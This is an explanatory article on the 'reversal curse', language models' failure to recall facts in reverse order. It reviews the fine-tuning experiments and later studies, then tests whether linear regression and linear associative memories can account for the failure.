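# Can linear regression explain why language models fail to reverse facts, and where does such theory stop for deep networks?

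## The failure to be explained: facts that can be recalled in only one direction

The reversal curse is the failure of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to recall a fact in the reverse of the order in which they learned it. A model trained on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may correctly say who Tereshkova was but be no more likely than chance to name her when asked who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named the effect and provided much of the standard evidence for it. Several explanations have followed, including one by Wu, Yang and Wang that uses only simple linear regression, the fitting of a straight line to data. Whether linear regression can explain the curse depends on what exactly fails, and describing that requires a few terms.

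### How a language model learns a sentence

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic training task is next-token prediction: given the tokens so far, it must assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. (Models that work strictly left to right like this are "autoregressive".) Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers, or vector, that training adjusts. Layers of arithmetic turn the vectors of the text so far into a score z(v) for every vocabulary token v, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

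p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

The probabilities add up to one, so any probability that one token gains, others lose.

Training usually measures how bad a prediction was with the cross-entropy loss, −log p(correct token). The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each of the model's adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters) would affect the loss, then shifts all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a small, chosen set of documents, which lets an experimenter insert facts that cannot have appeared in the pretraining data.

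Most current language models are transformers, networks that alternate two kinds of layer. An attention layer lets the computation at one token use the vectors at earlier tokens, so the computation at a pronoun can use information from a name ten words back. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. A transformer's answer can therefore draw on a fact stored in the weights during training or on an in-context fact, meaning one that appears in the current input, where attention can access it directly.

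One training sentence in the experiments below is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." The loss for this sentence is a sum of terms, one per token. Several terms reward the model for predicting the film given the name. The tokens of the name also contribute terms, but they come before the description, so no term rewards the model for producing "Daphne Barrington" after the film's title. This omission appears to matter, since *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that reverse recall requires training that makes the first-named entity a prediction target. But the loss alone does not imply that reverse recall must fail, because networks routinely learn abilities that no single term rewards. For example, the same model can answer a question about Barrington in wording that never appeared in training. Finding out whether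 it can also answer in the other direction requires an experiment.

### Thirty invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent celebrities and descriptions, with each description meant to fit exactly one person. They randomly split the name-description pairs into three groups of thirty. Every training sentence put the name first in the first group and the description first in the second. The third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents. The experimenters never tested this group; they included it to give the model being trained a chance to learn that facts of this kind hold in both directions. Each fact had thirty paraphrases per order, all of which kept that order, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

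They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an older family of OpenAI models, and tested each fact with ten new prompts in each direction. A forward query gives A and asks for B, as in training, while a reverse query gives B and asks for A. They took the model's most probable output and counted only exact matches as correct. The table lists the results for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and for a later run that trained the smallest one on a much larger dataset.

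| Model and data | Order in training | Forward query | Reverse query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, 30 facts × 30 paraphrases | Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3 175B, 30 facts × 30 paraphrases | Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3 350M, 100 facts × 100 paraphrases | Name first | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3 350M, 100 facts × 100 paraphrases | Description first | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The gap between 50.0% and 96.7% in the forward column is partly an artefact of the scoring, since a name is much easier to reproduce letter for letter than a description. The scoring does not explain the low results in the reverse column, where even picking one of thirty names at random would score 3.3%.

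Zero accuracy could still hide some learning. If training had raised the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the name would still never be the top answer, and accuracy would stay at zero. The experimenters therefore ran a more sensitive test on the name-first facts. They compared P(n | d), the probability that the model gives to the correct name n after the description d, with P(n′ | d), the probability it gives to a randomly chosen wrong name. If training on "n is d" had left even a weak association from d back to n, P(n | d) should tend to be larger. They compared the logarithms of the two probabilities across thirty facts, in three training runs for each of four sizes of GPT-3. A statistical test found no significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name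 and −10.28 for the random one. This result gives the reversal curse its strict definition, which is that after training on a fact in one order, the correct answer to the reverse query is no more likely than a random answer of the same kind.

"The Reversal Curse" acknowledges that a negative result is hard to prove, because some untried setup might have worked. It reports tests with different learning rates and batch sizes, and with Llama-1, a family of models from Meta. It also tests prompt tuning, which leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains only a few vectors placed in front of the input. Reverse recall stayed at chance in every test.

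The same failure appeared in an experiment that trained Llama-1 models on instructions for answering particular questions. When the instructions put the question first, as in "Answer this question with that answer", the models later answered more than 80% of held-out questions correctly, but accuracy stayed below 7% when the answer came first. The authors attribute those few correct answers to luck. The training data also included a thousand worked examples to show what the instructions were for.

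The models did reverse statements that were in the prompt. The experimenters gave three worked examples of the task, followed by the statement, and asked for it the other way round. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 on both orders, and seven of the eight scores were 100%. The other, from the smallest model, was 96.67%.

These results come from fine-tuning on a small synthetic dataset, and pretraining might be different. But in concurrent work, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on synthetic facts and found that they also failed completely to recall them in reverse. Grosse and colleagues estimated how strongly individual training examples influence a model's outputs, and found that examples in the matching order had far more influence than reversed ones.

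### Tom Cruise's mother

In the best-known example of the curse, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This example comes from a different and weaker experiment. Berglund and colleagues took the thousand most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It could name the parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they then gave it the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 succeeded in 33% of cases, even though they allowed it ten attempts per question and counted one correct answer as success.

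These figures date from 2023, and even then they were only suggestive. The reversal curse concerns facts that training presented in only one order. Experimenters can ensure this when they invent the celebrities, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it for real ones. If the web contains many pages that go from Tom Cruise to his mother and a few that go the other way, the score of 33% may reflect those few, and is weak evidence of what a model does with a fact it has met in only one order. A low score could also have causes unrelated to the curse. GPT-4 may have been trained to withhold information about private individuals, so Berglund and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and the gap remained. Celebrities' parents also have obscure and ambiguous names, and the test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already passed the forward test. Mary Lee Pfeiffer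 goes by more than one name, and for this reason Berglund and colleagues conceded in the discussion of their paper that the headline example was badly chosen.

### Newer models

The failure still occurs on the controlled version of the test. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same invented celebrities. In the original name-first training, names never appear as answers, so the model might fail only because it has no habit of producing them. To rule this out, the researchers added 120 training examples that asked the model to output a random name from the dataset with no description. Reverse recall still failed, and allowing up to sixteen attempts per question did not improve it.

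They also trained a version of the model to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, with rewards for correct answers. This helped somewhat. Given a description of a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model went through the celebrities it could name, recalling that one was an architect, the next a hoverboard racer, and another a novelist. Each step is a forward query, from name to description, followed by a comparison. The model can therefore find the right name without recalling it from the description, but only if that name is among its guesses and it checks the match correctly. Accuracy on a single attempt remained low, and putting the training data in the prompt worked better than every other method.

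There is one qualification about what counts as a fair test. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025)

In some reported cases, fine-tuned models did reverse facts that were part of a larger structure of knowledge. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore distinguish strict reversals, where a model can reach the answer only by reversing the fact, from those where it can also get there by chaining other trained facts. Strict reversals remain hard, and they are the ones that matter for explaining the reversal curse.

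The gap has become much smaller on real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A question was direct if its answer came second in the Wikipedia text and reverse if its answer came first. Among facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it recalled 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Letting the model reason before answering cut the difference from 9 points to 2. All but one of the thirteen models did worse on reverse questions.

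The nine-point gap is much smaller than the collapse to zero in the fine-tuning experiments, but the two results do not conflict. A fact on Wikipedia has usually appeared elsewhere, often in the other order, and a model trained on both orders does not have to reverse the fact. The Wikipedia test therefore measures how much of the problem still shows after ordinary pretraining. Newer models have been released since both studies. The studies establish that the one-way failure persisted beyond the models of 2023, and that a user of a good reasoning model would now seldom notice it.

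Calderon and colleagues also found that when they offered the answers as multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. From this they infer something stronger, that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one. This inference seems premature. A multiple-choice question includes A among the options, so a model can recall forward from each option and check which one leads to B, much as Gemini did with its list of celebrities. One would expect models to recognize the answer this way even if their weights held only the forward association.

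### What "is" means

The oldest objection to this work is about grammar. A commenter on the researchers' forum post, *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, pointed out that "the apple is red" does not imply "red is the apple". Readers of *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, made the same objection, noting that "Socrates is a man" does not imply "man is Socrates". Even the researchers' original example, that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany, depends on where the count starts, because the ninth chancellor since 1871 is Friedrich Ebert. If most sentences with "is" cannot be reversed, a model might be right not to reverse them.

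This is a fair criticism of the wording. The first version of the abstract included the phrase "a basic failure of logical deduction". A later version drops that phrase and replaces the Scholz example with one about Tereshkova. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a clearer formulation, in which a model is trained on a fact A R B, where R is some relation, and then asked for A given B and the inverse relation R⁻¹. For example, the inverse of "is the parent of" is "is the child of". If the fact supports no inverse, swapping A and B does not test reversal.

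The objection is much weaker as an explanation of the experiment. The invented facts say that someone is *the* composer of a piece, so there is one right answer. As a commenter on Language Log observed, "the" signals identity, whereas "a composer" would signal membership of a group. Berglund and colleagues also replied that if "is" were ambiguous to the model, it should give some weight to both readings, which would raise the probability of the correct name, but they found no increase. They added that even an irreversible relation provides information about the reverse direction. If A mothered B, we can expect B to know A, so a link from B to A would be useful.

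The in-context result also suggests that the ambiguity of "is" does not explain the failure, since the models had no trouble reversing sentences with the same "is" when those sentences were in the prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt also included three worked examples showing that reversal was wanted. But the fine-tuning data contained a similar hint, thirty facts stated in both orders, and it did not help the models reverse the other facts.

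Another commenter proposed that a model trained repeatedly on "A is B", and never on "B is A", might learn that people avoid saying the second. In that case, the correct name should be less likely than a random one. In eleven of the twelve runs, it was slightly less likely. But this is weak evidence, because none of the differences is significant, the runs all use the same thirty facts, and training that used some of the random names as answers may have made those names more likely.

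### What an explanation has to reproduce

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of trained networks, called the result unsurprising in the same forum thread, on the ground that a fact stored as a lookup from A to B contains no entry for B. Any account, that one or a regression line, has to reproduce five findings:

- Reverse recall is at chance, in probability as well as in accuracy. A theory that predicts a weakened but usable reverse association predicts too much.
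- The failure occurs with one-to-one facts, so it cannot come from reverse questions having several good answers.
- It occurs whichever order training used. Names may be easier to produce than descriptions, but that difference cannot be the cause.
- Paraphrases that keep the order did not cure it, and neither did scale, from 350 million parameters to 175 billion.
- The same models reverse a fact almost perfectly when it is in-context. Whatever is missing is missing from what training on the fact wrote into the weights.

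## Fitting a regression line and using it backwards

The line that best predicts a son's height from his father's differs from the line that best predicts the father's height from the son's, even though both are fitted to the same families. Wu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Exploring the reversal curse and other deductive logical reasoning*, argued that the reversal curse already occurs in linear regression, the simplest kind of learning. The argument takes up a short passage of the paper, which mostly compares GPT-style models with BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. They call the argument "more intuitive and less rigorous" than other accounts, and separately claim that theory cannot go further. The regression argument is simple enough to check line by line.

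### Presidents as numbers

Wu and colleagues let X be a politician's name and Y a description of the office that politician held. One training pair is "Jimmy Carter" and "the 39th president of the United States". They assume that pairs come independently from one joint distribution, that no string is both a name and a description, and that a fixed code gives each string its own number. For example, "Jimmy Carter" might become 2.7 and "the 39th president of the United States" 6.1. Learning that A is B then amounts to fitting a straight line that predicts Y from X.

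A reverse query supplies the number for a description, Y, and requires the number for the name, X. The best line for predicting X from Y has a different slope from the forward line. Wu and colleagues consider plug-in reversal, which "blindly" keeps the forward slope and intercept and feeds in Y in place of X. They find that the gap between its output and the best reverse prediction can become "infinitely large" if one adjusts the variances of X and Y.

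Plug-in reversal puts a description into a formula built for names. It is worth considering because a language model also uses the same set of weights for forward and reverse queries.

### Two lines through the same data

We need a few standard quantities to derive the lines. E[X] is the average of X. The variance, Var(X), is the average squared distance of X from E[X], and its square root is the standard deviation, or SD. The covariance, Cov(X,Y), is the average of (X − E[X])(Y − E[Y]). It is positive if X and Y tend to be above their averages together. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two SDs, and it lies between −1 and 1.

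The forward line predicts Y as a + bX. Least squares chooses the intercept a and the slope b to make the average squared error as small as possible:

minimize E[(Y − a − bX)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = E[Y] − bE[X], so the line passes through the point where both variables are average. Putting this value of a back into the formula leaves

Var(Y) − 2b Cov(X,Y) + b² Var(X),

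which is a parabola in b. Its lowest point is at

b = Cov(X,Y) / Var(X).

Reverse regression predicts X as c + dY and minimizes the squared error in X instead. The algebra is the same with the letters swapped:

d = Cov(X,Y) / Var(Y) and c = E[X] − dE[Y].

The two slopes have the same numerator but different denominators. On a scatterplot with X along the bottom, the forward line minimizes vertical misses and the reverse regression line minimizes horizontal ones. Wu and colleagues call the second line the "true" regression function with X and Y reversed. Strictly, it is the best straight-line predictor of X from Y, since the average of X for a given Y need not follow a straight line. It does if the two variables are jointly normal, in which case the scatterplot forms an oval cloud.

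Reverse regression also differs from the forward line solved for X, X = (Y − a)/b. Suppose Y depends on X plus random noise. Among the pairs with an unusually high Y, some have a high X and others have an ordinary X with large positive noise, so their average X is less extreme than the solved line implies. When both variables are measured in SDs, reverse regression has slope ρ and the solved line has slope 1/ρ. The two regression lines coincide only if the correlation is exactly 1 or −1, according to a course handout from Michigan State University.

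### A slip in the printed formula

The published derivation goes wrong at the plug-in step. Wu and colleagues state the forward intercept correctly, as E[Y] − bE[X]. Feeding Y into the forward line should therefore give

bY + E[Y] − bE[X] = b(Y − E[X]) + E[Y].

What they print is

b(Y − E[Y]) + E[X].

The printed intercept swaps the two averages. The same formula appears in the preprint, *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023), so a typesetter did not introduce the swap. The formula keeps the forward slope but shifts the line to pass through the right averages for a reverse prediction, whereas someone blindly reusing the fitted coefficients would also keep the original intercept.

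For example, suppose X has average 0 and variance 1, Y has average 5 and variance 4, and their correlation is 0.8. The covariance is then 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 1.6, so the forward line is Y = 5 + 1.6X and the reverse slope is 1.6/4 = 0.4. The table shows the estimate of X when Y is at its average and when Y is one SD above it.

| Method | Formula | Y = 5 | Y = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse regression | 0.4(Y − 5) | 0 | 0.8 |
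| Forward line, inverted | (Y − 5)/1.6 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Plug-in reversal | 1.6Y + 5 | 13 | 16.2 |
| Plug-in reversal as printed | 1.6(Y − 5) | 0 | 3.2 |

The correct plug-in answer at Y = 7 is 16.2, for a variable whose average is 0 and whose SD is 1. The printed formula gives 3.2, which is also a poor estimate but a far less absurd one. One can split the gap between plug-in reversal and reverse regression into two parts:

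(b − d)(Y − E[Y]) + (1 + b)(E[Y] − E[X]).

The first part comes from using the wrong slope, and the second from the difference between the averages. At Y = 7, the two parts are 2.4 and 13, which add up to the full gap of 15.4. The printed formula includes only the first part.

So the slip makes plug-in reversal look better than it is, but the main conclusion still holds because the first part can grow without limit by itself. The difference b − d equals ρ times (SD of Y/SD of X − SD of X/SD of Y), which can be made arbitrarily large for any fixed correlation other than zero if Y is spread out enough compared with X. The slip also hides a condition, since equal variances are enough to make the error vanish in the printed version, but the averages generally have to match as well in the correct one.

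### Inverting a line or fitting a new one

Since at least 1939, statisticians have argued about how to use a fitted line backwards, a problem they call calibration. Parker, Vining and colleagues describe a case from NASA in *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*. A small test aircraft carries sensors that turn the angle of each control into an electrical signal. Engineers set the angles precisely in the laboratory and record the signals, but in flight they have only the signals and need to work out the angles.

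They can invert the forward line or refit, using reverse regression. According to *A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (2014), Eisenhart took the first approach in 1939. Krutchkoff proposed the second in 1967, after simulations in which it had a smaller mean squared error. (The names are a trap for readers. "Inverse" regression means inverting the line in the NASA paper, and means refitting in Shalabh and Toutenburg (2005), in *Consequences of Departure from Normality on the Properties of Calibration Estimators*.)

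Krutchkoff's proposal started a long dispute. Williams objected in 1969 that mean squared error was an unfair standard. Inverting a line means dividing by its estimated slope, which can fall arbitrarily close to zero if the errors are normally distributed. The inverted estimate then has infinite variance, so refitting always has the lower mean squared error. Parker and colleagues reply that this danger is only theoretical for a decent instrument. If the true slope is 1 and the standard error of its estimate is 0.01, an estimate of zero would be a hundred standard errors away.

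In their simulations, the choice of method mattered when the noise was large. With noise at 1% of the slope, both methods gave 95% prediction intervals about 0.06 wide. With noise at 50% and six readings, the intervals at the edge of the range were about 6.5 wide from inverting and 2.9 from refitting. But refitting had a bias that more data did not remove. With the same noise and ten readings at each end of the range, its estimates there were off by 0.18 on average, compared with less than 0.02 for inverting. *Exact Mean Squared Error Comparisons of the Inverse and Classical Estimators* proves that neither method always has the smaller mean squared error, in a version of the problem with several readings for each unknown.

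The bias arises because reverse regression pulls every estimate towards the average X in the training data. In the NASA laboratory that average reflects only the angles the engineers chose, but in other problems it is real information. Sundberg (1999), in *Multivariate Calibration*, therefore distinguishes controlled calibration, where the experimenter chooses the values of X, from natural calibration, where X and Y both vary by themselves. His later paper, *Small sample bias and selection bias effects in multivariate calibration* (2005), gives the example of 344 slaughter pigs. Finding a pig's percentage of lean meat requires dissection, so it is predicted from quicker measurements of weight, fat and muscle. If the pigs represent the population, the ideal predictor is the regression of lean meat percentage on those measurements, which is reverse regression in the notation used here.

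Even then, the sample has to be representative. Sundberg also fitted the predictor to pigs with extreme meat percentages, whose spread was 1.3 times the natural one. The predictions then exaggerated the differences between pigs. For each extra point of predicted lean meat, the actual figure rose by only about 0.8 points.

Wu and colleagues assume that names and descriptions come from a joint distribution, which makes their problem natural calibration, so they were right to use reverse regression as the benchmark. *A Note on the Problem of Statistical Calibration* (Lwin and Maritz, 1980) proposed another predictor for this case as an alternative to refitting. Neither that predictor nor the dispute involves plug-in reversal. At NASA, plug-in reversal would mean entering a voltage where the formula expects an angle, then reading the resulting voltage as an angle. Number codes for strings have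 no units, so the mistake is harder to see.

### The plug-in answer keeps all the information

Language models answer reverse queries at chance level. Plug-in reversal fails in a different way.

The plug-in output and the reverse-regression estimate are both straight-line functions of Y, and their slopes always have the same sign because both have the covariance in the numerator. Unless the covariance is zero, the two predictions are perfectly correlated. In the worked example, subtracting 13 from any plug-in answer and dividing by 4 gives exactly the best reverse prediction: (16.2 − 13)/4 = 0.8. Sorting thirty descriptions by plug-in answer would therefore produce the same order as sorting them by the best answer. Plug-in reversal distinguishes descriptions as well as any straight line can, but its errors are much larger than those from guessing the average of X every time, and neither result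 is chance-level performance.

The repair also needs only two constants, a slope and an intercept, which are the same for every fact. Anyone with a modest number of pairs could estimate them by fitting the reverse line, and could then reverse all the other pairs equally well. Berglund and colleagues gave their models something very similar, thirty facts that appeared in both orders, and the models still could not reverse the rest. If the problem were a wrong slope and intercept, those thirty facts should have mostly fixed it.

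### Other numbers for the same strings

The size of the plug-in error depends on the averages and variances of X and Y. Here those depend on an arbitrary code, whereas in a physical problem they are properties of the world. For example, multiplying the code for every description by a thousand makes the plug-in error enormous without changing any fact about the presidents.

Recoding both variables to have average 0 and variance 1 removes the error just as easily, and is always possible if both variables vary. Both slopes then equal ρ and both intercepts equal 0, so the forward line and the reverse-regression line have the same formula, and plug-in reversal gives the best linear answer. In the worked example, Y = 7 becomes 1 in the new units, and the forward line turns this into 0.8, which is the right estimate of X in those units.

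This happens in real data too. Rafalab's *Regression*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses the family heights that Francis Galton collected when he developed the method. Its line for predicting a son's height in inches is 37.3 + 0.46 times the father's height, and its line for predicting the father's height is 40.9 + 0.41 times the son's. For a 72-inch son, the second line predicts a father of about 70.4 inches. Putting the son's height into the first line, which is meant to take a father's height, also gives about 70.4. Inverting the first line gives 75.4. Fathers and sons have nearly the same average height and spread, so Galton's data show hardly any reversal curse.

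The variances also make the error depend on the order of training. Suppose both averages are zero, the correlation is 0.8, and the SD of Y is ten times that of X. After training from X to Y, a reverse query one SD above average gives an answer that is off by about 79 SDs of X. After training from Y to X, the error is about 0.8 SDs of Y, roughly the same as always guessing the average. Language models failed with either order of training. Regression could account for that only if the codes happened to have suitable averages and spreads, and there is no reason why they should.

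### One-to-one facts

Wu and colleagues define the curse for cases where A and B identify each other uniquely, as with the invented celebrities.

Suppose the codes for such facts lie exactly on a sloping line, say Y = 5 + 2X. The correlation is then 1, so inverting and refitting both give X = (Y − 5)/2. At Y = 7 they give the correct answer, 1, while plug-in reversal gives 19. The two fitted numbers are therefore enough to answer every reverse query, and the failure comes entirely from the stipulation that nobody will do the subtraction and division. Nothing in the regression justifies that stipulation, but it needs explaining because language models fail on exactly the kind of fact for which the forward line would be perfectly reversible.

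A plausible answer is that a language model cannot invert its own weights. This would explain the failure to reverse facts by what a network can do with its weights, without using the two slopes.

### Thirty facts and two coefficients

A line has a more basic problem with forward queries. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two arbitrary points but generally not through a third. Yet the largest GPT-3 learned thirty description-first facts almost perfectly in the forward direction.

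Suppose we randomly number the names from 1 to 30, and separately do the same for the descriptions. A name's number is then unrelated to its description's number, so the expected covariance is zero. A sample this small will still show some correlation by chance. Its typical size is about 0.19, using the approximation √((1 − r²)/(N − 2)) from Rafalab's chapter, where r is the correlation and N the number of pairs. A regression line with that correlation accounts for only 3% or 4% of the variance in Y. A perfectly flat line would predict 15.5 for everyone, which after rounding is right for one person in thirty. A model like this has no reversal curse because it hasn't learned the facts in either direction.

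More orderly codes would help. If the codes for names followed birth dates and the codes for descriptions followed the number of the presidency, a line could pick up a real trend, since later presidents were mostly born later. The example from Wu and colleagues, which has offices in chronological order, suggests such a trend. The trend would help in guessing about a president who was not in the data, but knowing that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" doesn't help in working out what the next invented person did.

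In the extreme case, each president and his description could share a number, such as 39 for Carter. The forward line Y = X would then be perfect, and so would plug-in reversal, but whoever wrote the code would have put the facts into it, leaving nothing for the regression to learn. Arbitrary codes therefore fail to reproduce language models' forward recall, while codes aligned well enough to reproduce it also make the reverse answers easy to recover.

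Coding names as numbers also misrepresents errors. If the correct name has code 12 and the line predicts 12.4, the squared error is small, as if the prediction were nearly right. But the person with code 13 is no better an answer than the person with code 30. A language model scores each token separately, so it never has to average two names.

Regression matches one of the findings. Repeating every training pair thirty times does not change the fitted line, much as paraphrases in the same order did not improve reverse recall. This match is only weak support for the regression account, because repetition does not improve the forward line either. Regression also has no counterpart to a fact in the prompt, so it cannot address in-context reversal.

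### What the forward fit leaves open

Fitting a line to predict Y from X does not fit it to predict X from Y. The forward loss measures only errors in Y, so choosing a and b to give a better estimate of X does not in itself lower the loss.

When the data are noisy, even knowing the forward line exactly is not enough to determine the reverse one. In the worked example, if the forward line Y = 5 + 1.6X and the distribution of X stay fixed, changing the noise alone changes the best estimate of X at Y = 7. The estimate is 1.25 with no noise, where the variance of Y is 2.56. It is 0.8 with the original noise, and 0.2 with enough noise to raise the variance of Y to 16.

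This stronger version does not carry over to one-to-one facts. By Bayes' rule,

P(name | description) = P(description | name) × P(name) / P(description).

Suppose a model gives the correct description a probability close to 1 after the right name and close to 0 after every other name. Given the description, the right name must then be far more probable than any other, unless the model gave it an extremely low probability to begin with. The forward probabilities therefore determine the reverse answer for these facts. A reasoning model can find that answer by recalling forward from candidate names, as Gemini sometimes did, but training doesn't teach models to predict the name directly from the description.

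In regression, that prediction goes untrained because the two directions have separate coefficients, a and b for one and c and d for the other, and fitting the first pair does not change the second. In a language model, each training step on "A is B" changes weights that the model also uses when B comes first. The step could therefore in principle make A more likely after B, but in the experiments it did not.

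## Replacing single numbers with vectors: a linear memory for facts

Linear regression can reproduce the reversal curse if each name and description is a vector instead of a single number. With single numbers, a nonzero slope affects the prediction for every nonzero input, so a slope fitted to names also affects predictions for descriptions. A matrix, however, can map one vector to another while mapping a third to zero.

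### From a slope to a matrix

Give each entity a list of d numbers. Write a₁, a₂, … for the vectors of the names and b₁, b₂, … for the vectors of the matching descriptions. A matrix W with d rows and d columns takes the place of the slope, and least squares fits it to the forward direction by minimizing the sum over all facts of

|bᵢ − Waᵢ|²,

where |v|² is the sum of the squared entries of v. To answer a query x, the model computes Wx and gives every candidate token y the score y·(Wx). The dot represents the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The candidate with the highest score is the answer.

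A matrix used in this way is a linear associative memory. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace the idea to 1972 work by Kohonen, Anderson and others, and note that it has recently attracted attention as a model of how language models recall facts. The method is still linear regression, which Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe as mathematically equivalent to a shallow neural network.

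Storing facts is easiest if the name vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero. The matrix

W = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + bₙaₙᵀ

then fits all n facts exactly. Each term is an outer product. The entry of baᵀ in row r and column c is the r-th number of b times the c-th number of a. Multiplying this matrix by a vector x gives

(baᵀ)x = (a·x)b,

which is b scaled by the overlap between x and a. So when W multiplies a₁, the first term returns b₁ and all the others return zero. If the names are not orthogonal, the other terms add some interference, or crosstalk.

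W has d² adjustable numbers instead of a line's two, so forward recall is no longer a problem. With fewer facts than dimensions, infinitely many matrices fit the forward facts perfectly, but they can give different reverse answers. If the descriptions are also orthogonal to the names and to one another, adding a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ + … to W leaves every forward answer unchanged and makes every reverse answer correct. Both matrices have the same least-squares error, so the reversal curse has to come from how training picks one.

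### What gradient descent leaves alone

For a single fact, take the loss to be ½|b − Wa|². A step of gradient descent with step size η replaces W with

W + η(b − Wa)aᵀ.

The added matrix is the current error times the transposed input. Every later step adds another matrix of this kind, so after any amount of training

W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_T x_Tᵀ,

where W₀ is the matrix before training, x_t is the input at step t, and e_t is the error at that step times the step size. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, explain that this result goes back to the 1960s and holds for any linear layer trained by gradient descent. The choice of loss changes the errors e_t but not the form of the sum, and the theorems on cross-entropy in the next section build on the same structure.

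Now give the trained matrix a query q:

Wq = W₀q + (x₁·q)e₁ + (x₂·q)e₂ + … + (x_T·q)e_T.

If q is orthogonal to every training input, all the dot products are zero and Wq = W₀q, so the output is the same as before training. In forward training, the inputs are all names. In a reverse query, the input is a description, and if its vector is orthogonal to the name vectors, training has no effect on the answer.

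More training on the same facts does not help, because it only adds terms with the same inputs. Berglund and colleagues also included examples of other facts in both orders in their training data. Those examples use other descriptions as inputs, which also contribute nothing if they are orthogonal to q. Unlike a regression line, the matrix has to learn each reversal separately, as the language models apparently did.

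### Three facts in a six-by-six matrix

The simplest orthogonal vectors are one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. As an example, we use three names (Tereshkova, Carter and Barrington) and three descriptions (first woman in space, 39th president, and director of "A Journey Through Time"), and treat each of the six as a single token. Tereshkova is then (1,0,0,0,0,0), and the director description is (0,0,0,0,0,1). Each entry of W is the score of its row's token after its column's token. After training from W₀ = 0 on the three forward facts, W is:

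| Output | Tereshkova | Carter | Barrington | First woman | President | Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tereshkova | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barrington | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First woman | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| President | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Director | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forward facts fill the bottom-left block. Reverse recall would need the same diagonal of ones in the top-right block, where the columns are descriptions and the rows are names.

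With a step size of 0.5, the first step on the Tereshkova fact raises the entry in her column and the "First woman" row from 0 to 0.5. The error is then half as large, so the next step adds 0.25, and after ten steps the entry is 0.999. No step changes the top right block, so if the matrix had started with small random numbers, that block would still contain them at the end.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) make this point with the one-hot case in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, then show a similar pattern in a much larger network. They trained a 24-layer transformer on synthetic facts, 140 in both orders and 60 in only one, and recorded how highly it scored each entity after each other entity. For the 60 one-way facts, the correct scores were large in the trained direction and close to zero in the other. This shows that the empty block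 is not limited to the six-token example. It does not prove that the same mechanism produced the transformer's scores, because the transformer has many matrices and nonlinear layers.

### Thirty facts in a thousand dimensions

One-hot vectors need one dimension per token, but language models have many more tokens than dimensions, so their token vectors cannot all be orthogonal. Random vectors are a more realistic choice because they are nearly orthogonal in a space with many dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 typically has a magnitude of about 1/√1000, or 0.032, and is as likely to be negative as positive.

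Draw such a vector for each of thirty names and thirty descriptions, and let W again be the sum of the outer products bᵢaᵢᵀ. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, note that one step of gradient descent produces this matrix if the loss simply rewards a high score for the right answer. The score of the correct description after the name aⱼ is

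bⱼ·(Waⱼ) = Σᵢ (bⱼ·bᵢ)(aᵢ·aⱼ).

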